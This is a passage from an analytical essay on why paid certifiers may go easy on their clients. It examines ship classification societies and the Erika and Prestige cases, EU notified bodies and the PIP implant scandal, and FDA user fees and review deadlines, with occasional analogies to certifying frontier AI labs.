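Passing on the records does not help much if the new society does a poor survey. The *Erika*, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker, broke in two off Brittany in December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. It had sailed under eight names and been through four classification societies. In 1998 it had moved from Bureau Veritas to the Italian society RINA, both IACS members, and RINA renewed its class after repairs in Montenegro. In November 1999, the month before the ship sank, a RINA surveyor saw corrosion but left it in class and scheduled thickness measurements for January.

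A Paris criminal court convicted RINA in 2008, along with the oil company Total and two men who represented the ship's owner and manager. It found that RINA had renewed the certificate after an inspection that fell below professional standards. RINA's fine was only €175,000, but the court made the four defendants jointly liable for about €192 million in damages. France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, upheld the convictions in 2012. RINA argued that it shared Malta's immunity from being sued because it had certified the ship on Malta's behalf, but the French courts rejected this argument.

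The *Prestige*, a 26-year-old Bahamian-flagged tanker classed by ABS, suffered a hull failure in a storm off north-west Spain in November 2002. The Spanish authorities ordered it out to sea, where it broke up and sank six days later. It spilled more than 60,000 tonnes of fuel oil. ABS had carried out a major survey of the ship in China in 2001 and an annual survey in the United Arab Emirates in May 2002. Spain alleged that the surveyors had passed a hull already badly weakened, and sued ABS in New York for about $1 billion.

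Spain lost its case against ABS in 2010, when the trial judge held that a classification society owes no duty of care to a coastal state that its client's ship might pollute. In 2012 an appeals court upheld the result on the narrower ground that Spain had too little evidence that ABS had been reckless. It did not decide whether a classification society owes coastal states a duty not to be reckless.

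The courts reached opposite outcomes, but on somewhat different questions. The French judges ruled after a full trial on how well RINA had done its survey, whereas the New York case ended before trial, so no American court decided whether ABS's surveys were sound. The difference in outcome still matters a great deal to a society considering a lenient survey, because *V*, the loss on exposure, might include the cost of a ruined coastline in France but little more than embarrassment in New York.

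RINA raised immunity again after the *Al Salam Boccaccio 98*, a ferry under the Panamanian flag, sank in the Red Sea in 2006 and more than 1,000 people died. Survivors and relatives sued in Genoa, and RINA argued that it had certified the ferry as Panama's delegate. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2020 that the Italian court could hear the case unless RINA had exercised public powers, as EU law understands them, and that doing a task delegated by a state was not enough. RINA had worked for payment under a private contract with the shipowner, and its job was to check the ship against requirements that others had set. The client-pays model weakened RINA's claim to immunity because it made the work look commercial. AI certifiers licensed by a state might make the same argument as RINA, and a legislature could rule it out in advance.

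### Supervising the societies

The sinking of the *Erika* led the EU to tighten its control of the societies. Under the current law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009), a member state can delegate statutory surveys only to a society that the European Commission has recognised. The Commission must assess each recognised society at least every two years, and may inspect ships at random to check the quality of the society's surveys.

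The regulation blocks some obvious ways of frustrating these checks. Societies' contracts must make certification conditional on the owner letting Commission inspectors aboard, and no contract term can restrict the Commission's access to information it needs. The Commission can fine a society up to 5% of its average yearly turnover from the work that the law covers. It must withdraw recognition from a society that tries to get an insurer or anyone else to reimburse the fine. Withdrawal is probably a greater threat than a fine, since it would end the society's statutory work for every EU flag.

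The regulation turns much of the IACS transfer procedure into law. The old society must hand over the ship's complete history, and the new one can't issue certificates until the overdue work is done. Societies have 72 hours to report changes and suspensions of class to the database that port inspectors use, and they must publish most of this information on their websites. DNV's *Ships with Class Suspended and/or Class Withdrawn*, for example, has columns for the date and reason of each decision. An owner whose ship loses its class can therefore no longer assume that the next society or customer won't know.

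The societies also had to set up an independent body by June 2011 to assess and certify their quality systems. This could repeat the original problem, because the body checks the societies that created it. To guard against that, the regulation requires the body to be able to act independently of the societies and requires the Commission to assess it periodically.

The European Parliament and Council also barred societies from depending substantially on one company for revenue, and from surveying ships if they have business or family links with the owners. A large society with thousands of ships can easily meet the revenue condition. A frontier AI certifier would find it much harder, because if it had only three labs as clients, it would get about a third of its income from each.

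### Scoring societies by the ships they pass

Port states, the countries whose harbours a ship visits, can inspect foreign ships and detain those that are unsafe to sail. These inspections are a back-check, in which someone else repeats part of the certifier's work. The shipowner does not choose the inspector or decide the classification society's score. The 27 active members of the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU) coordinate inspections in Europe and Canada. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), they made 16,474 inspections in 2025 and detained ships in 688 of them (4.18%).

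The Paris MoU holds a society responsible for a detention only if it involved a serious defect that the society should have caught in something it had certified. By that test, societies were responsible for roughly 100 of the 2025 detentions. The table gives figures for selected societies over three years.

| Society | Inspections, 2023–25 | Detentions attributed to the society | Rate | Paris MoU rating |
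|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 6,270 | 5 | 0.08% | High |
| DNV | 18,350 | 26 | 0.14% | High |
| Bureau Veritas | 12,261 | 31 | 0.25% | High |
| RINA | 6,878 | 25 | 0.36% | High |
| Nippon Kaiji Kyokai | 8,908 | 42 | 0.47% | High |
| Phoenix Register of Shipping | 700 | 8 | 1.1% | Medium |
| International Naval Surveys Bureau | 539 | 14 | 2.6% | Medium |
| Bulgarian Register of Shipping | 273 | 11 | 4.0% | Low |
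| "Other" societies, grouped together | 342 | 35 | 10.2% | Low |

Adding up the twelve IACS members gives 172 detentions in about 69,000 inspections, or 0.25%. For all the other societies in the Paris MoU's list, the rate is 2.7%, about eleven times as high. (Some inspections count towards more than one society, so these totals are approximate.)

That gap doesn't measure leniency, because careful owners may prefer strict societies, and lenient societies may be the only ones that accept neglected ships. Detention rates also vary by type of ship. In 2025, the Paris members detained general cargo ships in 6.8% of inspections, but container ships in only 2.0%. Leaving out defects that were not the society's fault removes some of this distortion. A more convincing test would follow the same ships before and after they changed society, as Jiang, Stanford and Xie did with bonds when S&P changed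 who paid for its ratings.

The ratings matter even if they partly reflect a society's clientele, because they affect how often inspectors board a ship. Under the Paris system, a low-risk ship can go two to three years between routine inspections, while a high-risk ship has one about every six months. The latest society ratings have fed into these risk profiles since 1 July 2026, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern*. An owner who picks a lenient society may therefore save on repairs but lose time in port.

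For small societies the scores are much less informative. The Paris MoU takes 2% as its benchmark and adds a margin for chance. For a society with *N* inspections, the upper limit for a medium rating is

0.02*N* + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(*N* × 0.02 × 0.98).

With 93 inspections, this comes to about 4.6, which the Paris MoU rounds to 5. Capital Register of Shipping had three detentions in 93 inspections, more than 20 times DNV's rate, and still received a medium rating. The margin is fair to an unlucky society, but it also lets a bad one avoid a lower rating until enough of its ships have been detained. Societies with fewer than 60 inspections in three years get no individual rating.

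The problem would be far worse in a table like this for AI certifiers. They might issue only a few dozen certificates a year to a handful of labs, with few visible failures, so a regulator would need to repeat some of the tests itself and count the errors.

### Ships that leave the group

Port inspectors can score only the ships that come into port. The Paris MoU warns that possibly substandard ships now pass through its members' coastal waters without calling at their harbours. Many belong to the "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry sanctioned oil from Russia, Iran and, until recently, Venezuela. S&P Global counted 940 tankers that had violated sanctions or were at high risk of doing so, with an average age of 20 years.

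Insurance coverage gives an idea of how far these ships have moved from the supervised market. The International Group, made up of mutual insurers, covers most of the world's merchant ships against oil spills and other liabilities. Its members generally require a ship to be classed by a society they approve. According to the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2025), only 29.4% of tankers carrying Russian crude had this cover in 2024. Among ships that carried no Russian cargo, the figure was over 90%.

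Some of these tankers first moved to another well-regarded society. Lloyd's List's *Russia's dark fleet tankers shift class to India Shipping Register* reported that about a third of the tankers classed by the Indian Register of Shipping, an IACS member, belonged to the dark fleet, another name for the shadow fleet. The Indian Register later reversed course, and its chairman, Arun Sharma, told Reuters that it had removed 235 ships, mostly oil tankers, since 2023, according to MarineLink's *India's Ship Certifier Cancels Certification for More Than 200 Vessels Amidst Sanctions* (2026). The same article warns that a ship that loses its class may keep sailing with less oversight than before.

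This result complicates the case for tougher certifiers. When a society drops a ship, the public is safer only if the ship then stops sailing or gets repaired. Carrying sanctioned oil pays well enough that many owners would rather do without a respectable certificate than give it up. The societies also dropped these ships because of sanctions, not bad hulls, so they were not necessarily the most dangerous ships, though many have probably become more dangerous since.

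The Russian Maritime Register's high rating from the Paris MoU means very little. IACS expelled the register in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and in November 2026 the EU's court upheld most of the sanctions against it, according to The Maritime Executive's *EU Court Upholds Restrictive Measures Imposed on Russian Maritime Register* (2026). It still has a high rating because inspectors attributed no detentions to it between 2023 and 2025, but they made only 146 inspections of its ships in that period, and fewer than ten in 2025. A clean record over 146 inspections is compatible with a true detention rate of about 2%, and it doesn't cover the ships that stayed away.

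In more extreme cases, the certifier may not exist. Recorded Future's *Cyber-Enabled Maritime Sanctions Evasion* (2026) identified more than 36 fake websites that posed as ship registries, classification societies, insurers and training centres, and tied them to 17 ships, most under sanctions. In one cluster, a fake registry's website endorsed fake societies, whose websites linked back to it as proof of their standing. Anyone who checked a certificate against the registry's website would have found that everything matched. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, listed 587 ships as flying false flags in November 2026, up from 529 in April, according to Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026).

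The supervised group still controls the way back to ordinary trade, which these owners may want. American officials have raised the possibility of returning seized tankers to it. The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Industry Highlights Conditions to "Rehabilitate" Shadow Fleet* (2026) reports the reply from INTERTANKO, a trade association of tanker owners, that the ships would first need new inspections, transparent ownership, recognised class and proper insurance. INTERTANKO's members compete with the shadow fleet and benefit from strict conditions, but these ones are sensible, since nobody has a reliable survey history for a ship that has spent years outside the system. Shared records and public scores have made it hard to escape a bad survey by moving from one IACS society to another, but they do little to constrain an owner who can find cargo, a flag and a buyer without them.

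## EU notified bodies and uneven licensing of certifiers

In the EU, every licensed certifier's approval of a medical device had the same legal value, so a manufacturer could look for a lenient certifier without giving anything up. Owners of shadow-fleet tankers, by contrast, had to give up a respectable certificate to escape strict surveyors.

EU law sets essential requirements for many kinds of product. A medical device, for example, must not endanger patients when doctors use it as intended. For riskier products, an outside organisation must confirm that the manufacturer meets the requirements. A national authority in each member state licenses, or "designates", these organisations and notifies the European Commission and the other member states, so they are known as notified bodies. The manufacturer may apply to any notified body designated for that type of product, in any member state,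 and pays for the assessment. If the body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the product and sell it throughout the EU.

### How one lenient authority affects every country

If each of 27 national authorities has an independent 5% chance of designating a body it should have turned down, there is about a 75% chance (1 − 0.95^27) that the EU has at least one weak body. A manufacturer with a doubtful device has good reason to find it.

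The authorities also have less reason to be strict than they would in a closed national market. A country with 2% of the EU's patients suffers only about 2% of the harm from a bad device certified there, but it keeps all the jobs and fees at the notified body. Flag states that compete for ships have much the same incentive, and American states would too if they licensed AI certifiers and accepted one another's certificates.

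### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants in southern France and said it exported them to more than 60 countries. It chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, as its notified body.

According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, TÜV Rheinland had two tasks. It assessed PIP's quality system, the company's procedures for designing, making and inspecting implants, which it first approved in October 1997. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV Rheinland also had to examine the design file, which specified a gel from the supplier NuSil. PIP submitted the file on 25 February 2004 and received its certificate 19 days later. Neither task routinely involved testing finished implants. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, according to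 Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with an unapproved industrial silicone, which was seven times cheaper than medical-grade gel according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland* (2017). TÜV Rheinland visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. When employees heard of an upcoming audit, they hid the unapproved gel. PIP also removed its purchases of that gel from its computerised records.

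But PIP did not falsify its records of buying the approved gel. In 2004 it bought none, yet it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. Anyone who compared those two figures would have had to ask what was inside the implants. TÜV Rheinland argued that the comparison was difficult because PIP bought many materials, made several products and could have been using up old stock. The French judges were not persuaded, and added that the auditors could simply have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

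In the account before the German courts, TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records, but in the French case its auditors acknowledged checking the purchasing department. The French account is more damaging because it means the auditors had access to the evidence and missed it.

French health inspectors discovered the unapproved gel in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. By then about 300,000 women had received its implants, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*. TÜV Rheinland told the French courts that PIP's reported rupture rate had stayed close to other manufacturers' until late 2009. If that is true, accident reports gave little warning, and *q*, the chance of exposure, was very low for about seven years.

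### Schmitt and the French lawsuits

Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. A German appeal court rejected the claim, partly because it thought certification was meant only to let products onto the market, not to protect patients. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's top court what the law required of a notified body.

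The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) held that a notified body's involvement is meant to protect the people who end up using the device. But it held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records. They had to take all necessary steps only once there was evidence that a device might not comply with the rules. Whether a patient could claim damages from a careless notified body depended on national law. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year, though in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body can, in principle, be liable to patients.

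That ruling leaves a gap, because a body that examines very little will find little evidence and so may never trigger its duty to look harder. The French courts largely closed the gap by asking what the auditors should have noticed.

French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2013, a commercial court in Toulon found it liable regardless of whether PIP had deceived it, as National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* explains. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that decision in 2015, which meant hundreds of women would have to repay their damages. The Cour de cassation ordered a retrial in 2018 (Hielard and Taix, 2018). In January 2017, the Toulon court ordered provisional payments of €3,000 each to 20,000 women in a second case. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) upheld TÜV Rheinland's liability in that case. Three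 months later, the appeal court in Paris found it liable in the first case, but only for the period from September 2006.

On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation settled that TÜV Rheinland was at fault but reopened the question of how much it owed. The Aix court had made it pay for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have spotted it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and sent the damages to the appeal court in Lyon. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, two rulings in 2024 confirmed that a certifier can be liable for failing to make unannounced inspections when the circumstances called for them. Their 2026 edition gives the same position.

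In February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). At that average, the 13,456 claims the same court had admitted in 2021 would cost about €223 million, although the later ruling on dates should reduce that. The loss on exposure, *V* in the rule on when leniency pays, was therefore substantial. But it came more than a decade after the audits, and a manager deciding in 2004 how hard to press a client could reasonably have expected to have left by then.

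### Deception or capture

In the criminal case against PIP's executives, the French courts recognised TÜV Rheinland as a victim of the fraud, according to Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*. This is compatible with the civil rulings, since a certifier can be both deceived and careless.

The PIP evidence doesn't establish capture, which requires a lasting bias in the certifier's judgement towards its client. It better supports the explanation that PIP deceived a certifier that did not check very carefully. PIP's employees hid the gel from the auditors, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had expected the auditors to ignore it. Nor does the evidence in these cases show that TÜV Rheinland treated PIP more leniently than its other clients, or ignored the missing gel purchases because it feared losing the fees.

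This doesn't show that the client-pays model is harmless. Under the old rules, unannounced visits were optional, and a notified body that insisted on them risked losing clients to other bodies. If many bodies avoided surprise visits for that reason, certification as a whole favoured manufacturers, even if nobody at TÜV Rheinland gave PIP special treatment. The PIP case can't show whether this happened, because it involves only one client and one certifier.

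### The fake hip and the fruit net

In 2012, undercover reporters from the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* set out to find how notified bodies treated a prospective client. They invented a metal hip implant based on a device that had already been recalled worldwide for safety reasons. They then asked 14 notified bodies in five countries, out of 78 that existed at the time, for quotations, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012).

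Many notified bodies told reporters that they were cheap and fast, and the reporters concluded that most were reluctant to demand clinical data, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes an organisation the reporters found in Seoul that offered certification for the European market. Medindia's *Joint Study Finds EU Agencies Responsible for Safety of Medical Devices* reports that three legally separate companies there worked under one umbrella organisation and advertised a "one stop service" that they said could help manufacturers "increase profit".

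In the other well-known test, Jet Schouten, a journalist on the Dutch television programme *Radar*, cut up a net bag of mandarin oranges, photographed the netting and offered it as vaginal mesh, an implant that surgeons use to support prolapsed organs. Schouten told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) that a certifier filmed with a hidden camera saw no problem with selling it. The Medical Republic's *Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?* dates the test to 2015 and says that the application relied on a fake literature review and that the notified body that saw "no problem" was in Austria. The test led to the Implant Files, an investigation by 252 journalists in 36 countries, published in 2018.

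These bodies had sent friendly replies to enquiries but had not issued certificates, and some might have rejected the devices after examining them properly. Schouten's fake review was also a deception, like PIP's hidden gel. But an assessor who asked for a sample of the mesh would presumably have recognised it as packaging.

A manufacturer with a bad device would search for the most accommodating notified body and needs only one. So it matters less here that the reporters may have looked for bad behaviour and publicised the worst they found, though that would be a serious flaw in a study of the average body. The tests are therefore better evidence than the PIP case that competition for clients was weakening the system, but they show this in sales pitches and not in final decisions.

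### Rebuilding the licensing system

The EU tried to make both certifiers and the authorities that license them stricter. Some reforms began in 2013, and most became part of the Medical Device Regulation (2017/745), which the EU adopted in 2017 and applied from May 2021. Every existing notified body had to apply for designation again under the new rules.

A national authority now assesses each applicant with a joint assessment team, normally of three experts, one from the Commission and two from other member states. Other governments can object before a designation takes effect. If such a team caught half of the mistakes in the earlier example, each authority's error rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of at least one weak body in the EU would fall from 75% to about 50%. This is a real improvement, but the standard must still be demanding because one weak licence is enough to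 cause the problem.

The new audit rules seem to address what went wrong at PIP. A notified body must visit the manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and test a sample of its devices. For devices in the highest risk class, it must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials the manufacturer bought matches the number of devices it made. The regulation also requires notified bodies to rotate their auditors and refers some high-risk devices to a panel of outside experts.

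Under the independence rules, a notified body can't pay its managers or assessors according to the results of their assessments, or sell consultancy to the manufacturers it might assess. It must also ensure that the work of its owners and sister companies doesn't compromise its independence. That requirement would make a one-stop service like the one in Seoul harder to defend.

The regulation also restricts shopping among notified bodies. A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment. It must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications, and the bodies must inform one another about them. These disclosure rules are similar to the rule that a ship's survey record follows it to a new classification society. But the regulation does not prevent a manufacturer from asking several bodies for quotations before it applies, as the *BMJ* and *Telegraph* reporters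 did.

The manufacturer still chooses and pays the notified body. Prescrire, a French journal critical of the drug and device industries, had objected to an early version of the reform, arguing that notified bodies' conflicts of interest made them unfit to judge high-risk devices at all. In the leniency rule, the regulation mainly raised *q* but left the client free to take its future business, *R*, elsewhere.

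### The shortage and the pressure to relax

The number of notified bodies fell from 78 in 2012 to about twenty when the regulation began to apply in May 2021, then recovered to 36 by the end of 2022 and roughly fifty by 2025. The fall doesn't measure how many bad certifiers the EU removed, because British bodies lost their status when the UK left the EU's single market, and some small bodies probably decided that a new designation would cost more than it was worth.

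The stricter EU system left too few certifiers for the work. More than 20,000 certificates from the old system needed replacing, or over 1,000 for each body designated in May 2021. By October 2022, notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications under the new regulation and issued about 2,000 certificates. According to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*, the EU extended the transition several times because of these bottlenecks. Older devices can now stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk, so patients have continued to rely on certificates from a system the EU had judged too lax.

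A queue of clients may also have made the remaining bodies more independent. A body with more applications than it can handle loses little by failing one client, because another will take its place. *R* is close to zero, at least until the backlog clears. A shortage of AI certifiers might not have this effect, because there are too few labs to form a queue.

Manufacturers and politicians mostly focused on the rules' drawbacks. In October 2024 the European Parliament called on the Commission to amend them, amid complaints about delays and companies withdrawing devices from the market, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025). Some of these complaints deserve to be taken seriously, since patients can suffer when a good device is unavailable as well as when a bad one is sold. An evaluation in 2024 and 2025 found that the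 rules had improved safety but imposed high and often disproportionate costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules on EU Medical and In Vitro*. About 90% of the industry's more than 38,000 companies are small or medium-sized.

The Commission had already proposed relaxing the supervision of certifiers. Medtech Insight's *European Commission Proposal To Free Up Notified Body Time* describes a plan to fully reassess each notified body after five years instead of three, to save time for everyone involved.

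On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed a much broader revision. Certificates would no longer expire after a fixed period, and notified bodies would review them periodically instead, according to Casus Consulting's *MDR/IVDR Reform Proposal COM(2025)1023* (2026). Notified bodies could carry out routine surveillance audits every two years instead of every year where justifiable, and would review fewer technical files. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) adds that the proposal would set time limits for assessments.

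Several of these changes would weaken safeguards against leniency. With fewer audits, auditors have fewer chances to notice something like PIP's missing gel, and a time limit discourages an assessor from pursuing an oddity late in the process. Expiry dates also help, as they do with ships, because approval lapses without the certifier having to confront its client. Without an expiry date, a notified body that has lost confidence in a device must withdraw the certificate itself. The risk is smaller, and the Commission's case stronger, for simple, well-understood devices.

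The Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve the proposal. It was still before the Parliament in March 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and Simmons & Simmons then expected adoption by the summer (*EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR*, 2026). It is unclear whether the legislators met that timetable. In May 2026 they rejected one part of the Commission's plans and kept medical devices that contain AI fully within the EU's AI Act, Gleiss Lutz reports.

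The shortage resulted from timing as well as strict licensing. The EU made every notified body requalify and every manufacturer seek a new certificate during the same few years, so demand peaked just as supply collapsed. It could have licensed enough bodies before setting the manufacturers' deadline. Frontier AI has no stock of old certificates to replace, but a government could still make the same mistake by requiring labs to hold a certificate before enough competent certifiers exist. It would then have to postpone the requirement or license applicants it would otherwise refuse.

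## FDA user fees and a public reviewer funded by industry

A device maker in the EU can choose among about fifty notified bodies, but a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must apply to a single federal agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company can't pick its reviewers or take a doubtful drug elsewhere, and it pays the same application fee whether the FDA approves the drug or turns it down. In the rule for when leniency pays, *F* (the fee that depends on a pass) and *R* (the future business that a client can take away) are therefore both zero. Critics have still accused the FDA of capture, largely because the drug industry now pays for most of the agency's drug reviews.

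### Who pays for a drug review

Until 1992, taxpayers funded the FDA's drug reviews. The reviews took more than 29 months on average, and 70% of new medicines were first approved in another country, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) was meant to speed up reviews. Companies agreed to pay fees, and in return the FDA promised to hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. The law was set to expire after five years, and Congress has renewed it six times, most recently in 2022.

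A company pays the first fee when it submits an application. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the fee is $4,600,753 if the application needs clinical data and half that if it doesn't, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The company also owes $416,857 a year for each approved product. Some applicants are exempt, including small companies submitting their first drug and companies developing drugs for rare diseases.

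Only approved drugs owe the FDA's yearly fee, but the way the agency sets the fee removes most of the incentive this would give it to approve them. Each year the FDA sets a target for total fee revenue, mainly by adjusting the previous year's target for inflation and workload. It raises 80% of the target from yearly fees, which it sets by dividing that amount by the number of products it expects to charge. In fiscal 2025 it divided $1,182,992,000 among 2,929 products, or $403,889 each, according to the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). One more approved product would have lowered every fee by about $138 and left the target unchanged. The agency also pools the money, so no company pays for its own review.

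The FDA now relies much more on the pool than it once did. Fees covered 7% of the cost of drug review in 1993, about half in 2008, and 77% in fiscal 2025, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. To keep fees from replacing public money, Congress lets the FDA spend them only if it also spends at least as much public money on drug review as it did in 1997, adjusted for inflation. But the cost of drug review has grown much faster than prices. By 2025 the minimum was $288 million, about 16% of the total, so the law would have let fees cover as much as 84%.

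### Pressure from deadlines

The FDA sets out its deadlines in a "commitment letter", which it negotiates with the industry before each renewal. It promises to act on 90% of standard applications for novel drugs within ten months of accepting them for review, and on 90% of priority applications within six. The current letter contains 42 such review goals. The FDA isn't legally required to meet them, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out, but it usually does. If it missed them, it would enter the next negotiation having broken its commitments to the industry.

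The FDA can also meet a deadline by refusing an application. It then sends a "complete response letter" listing the problems, and the company can fix them and resubmit. Of the applications filed in fiscal 2024, the FDA approved 76% of priority ones and 68% of standard ones in the first round, so it held back roughly a quarter to a third at the first attempt.

Deadlines matter most when a reviewer has doubts but not enough evidence to justify a refusal. Asking more questions could mean missing the deadline. Refusing meets the deadline but delays the drug, which angers the company and often patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the FDA sends too many refusals, called complete response letters, for drugs it could ultimately approve. Approving the drug meets the deadline without delaying it, and any harm will appear only later, if at all. In a 2002 survey by the health department's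 inspector general, 18% of FDA drug reviewers said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations about it. This doesn't establish that the pressure came from deadlines or companies, because it could also have come from a manager.

### Were rushed drugs less safe?

If deadlines make reviewers lenient, drugs approved just before a deadline should have more safety problems later. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) by checking whether each drug later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. They reported such problems in 14% of drugs approved shortly before a deadline and 3% of other drugs.

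The FDA found mistakes in Carpenter's data. He admitted leaving out four or five black box warnings but replied that the FDA's records had missed some too. In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Drugs approved near deadlines were therefore three times as likely to have problems, down from nearly five times in the original data.

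The dispute over a handful of warnings mattered so much because even the corrected result depends on few cases, about 13 drugs with problems in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 didn't belong there, the rates would be about 10% and 5%, a difference that could plausibly be chance.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues returned to the question with a larger analysis in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). Decisions piled up before deadlines, and drugs approved then again had more safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that this study also contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the 2008 study, so both sides had a position to defend. The confounding objection is serious because a difficult drug takes longer to review,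 which makes it more likely to reach the deadline, and it may also be more dangerous however long the FDA spends on it.

Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li avoided much of this problem in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2021) by studying informal deadlines, such as the end of a month or year. Whether a drug's review finishes in December has little to do with how difficult the drug is to review. Approvals in several countries rose at these times, and the drugs approved then had more reported harms. They estimated in a brief for the Cato Institute that rushed reviews caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The range is so wide that the exact figures deserve little weight.

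The result makes it more plausible that haste lowers the quality of reviews. It also weakens the link between haste and capture, because these deadlines came from the calendar rather than from negotiations with industry. A tax-funded agency whose staff wanted to finish their reviews before Christmas could make the same mistakes.

### Faster drugs and the number of withdrawals

The fees also sped up reviews, as Congress wanted. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Industry funding of the FDA* (2005), found that approvals sped up more than earlier trends would have predicted, and found no significant rise in the share of new drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons.

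Philipson, Berndt and colleagues compared the gains and losses in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008). They estimated that earlier access to drugs was worth the equivalent of at least 140,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit on the harm was about 56,000 years, which counted all the damage from drugs that companies had submitted under the new law and later withdrawn. They calculated the benefit by estimating the economic value of earlier sales and converting it into years of life, so that figure depends heavily on how well sales reflect a drug's benefit to patients.

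These findings and Carpenter's can both be right. The fees paid for more reviewers, which probably improved the typical review, while the deadlines may have harmed the few reviews that were running late. If the 88 deadline drugs had matched the others' 5% problem rate, about nine fewer would have had problems over 13 years. A comparison of withdrawal rates before and after 1992 could easily miss an effect that small, especially since many of the problems led to warnings rather than withdrawals.

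Withdrawals are also an imperfect test of capture, because the FDA has a large say in whether a drug stays on the market. An agency that was too friendly to companies when approving drugs might also be slow to press for the drugs' removal. A low withdrawal rate could mean that the drugs are safe or that nobody is looking hard enough for problems.

### The renewal bargain

The current law expires on 30 September 2027, and without a new one the FDA can't keep collecting the fees. Its reserves at the end of fiscal 2025 would have lasted about eleven and a half weeks. Fees paid $972 million in salaries that year. The 2022 deal funded 352 new posts, and the FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* describes a separate sum for hiring and keeping skilled staff as "subject to renegotiation". No single company can withhold this money, but the companies together help to decide the terms on which it continues,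 so in effect *R* has moved from the individual client to the industry.

Each renewal begins with a public meeting. The FDA then negotiates with the industry, publishes the proposed commitment letter, takes comments and sends its recommendations to Congress, which makes the final decision. The FDA opened the current round in July 2025, and the technical talks ended by May 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII*. It published the proposed letter for 2028 to 2032 on 14 August 2026 and gave the public until 16 October to comment (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). The recommendations are due in Congress by 15 January 2027.

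The law gives patient and consumer groups a smaller part in the negotiations. The FDA must discuss their views with them at least once a month during the talks and publish minutes of its meetings with industry. Between 4 November 2025 and 9 January 2026, the agency held 57 sessions with industry and three with these groups, according to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. These counts exaggerate the difference, because the industry talks ran in six parallel groups. But patient and consumer groups could only comment on the text that industry negotiators were working on. After the talks closed, they asked the FDA to consider holding short meetings to explain the technical content.

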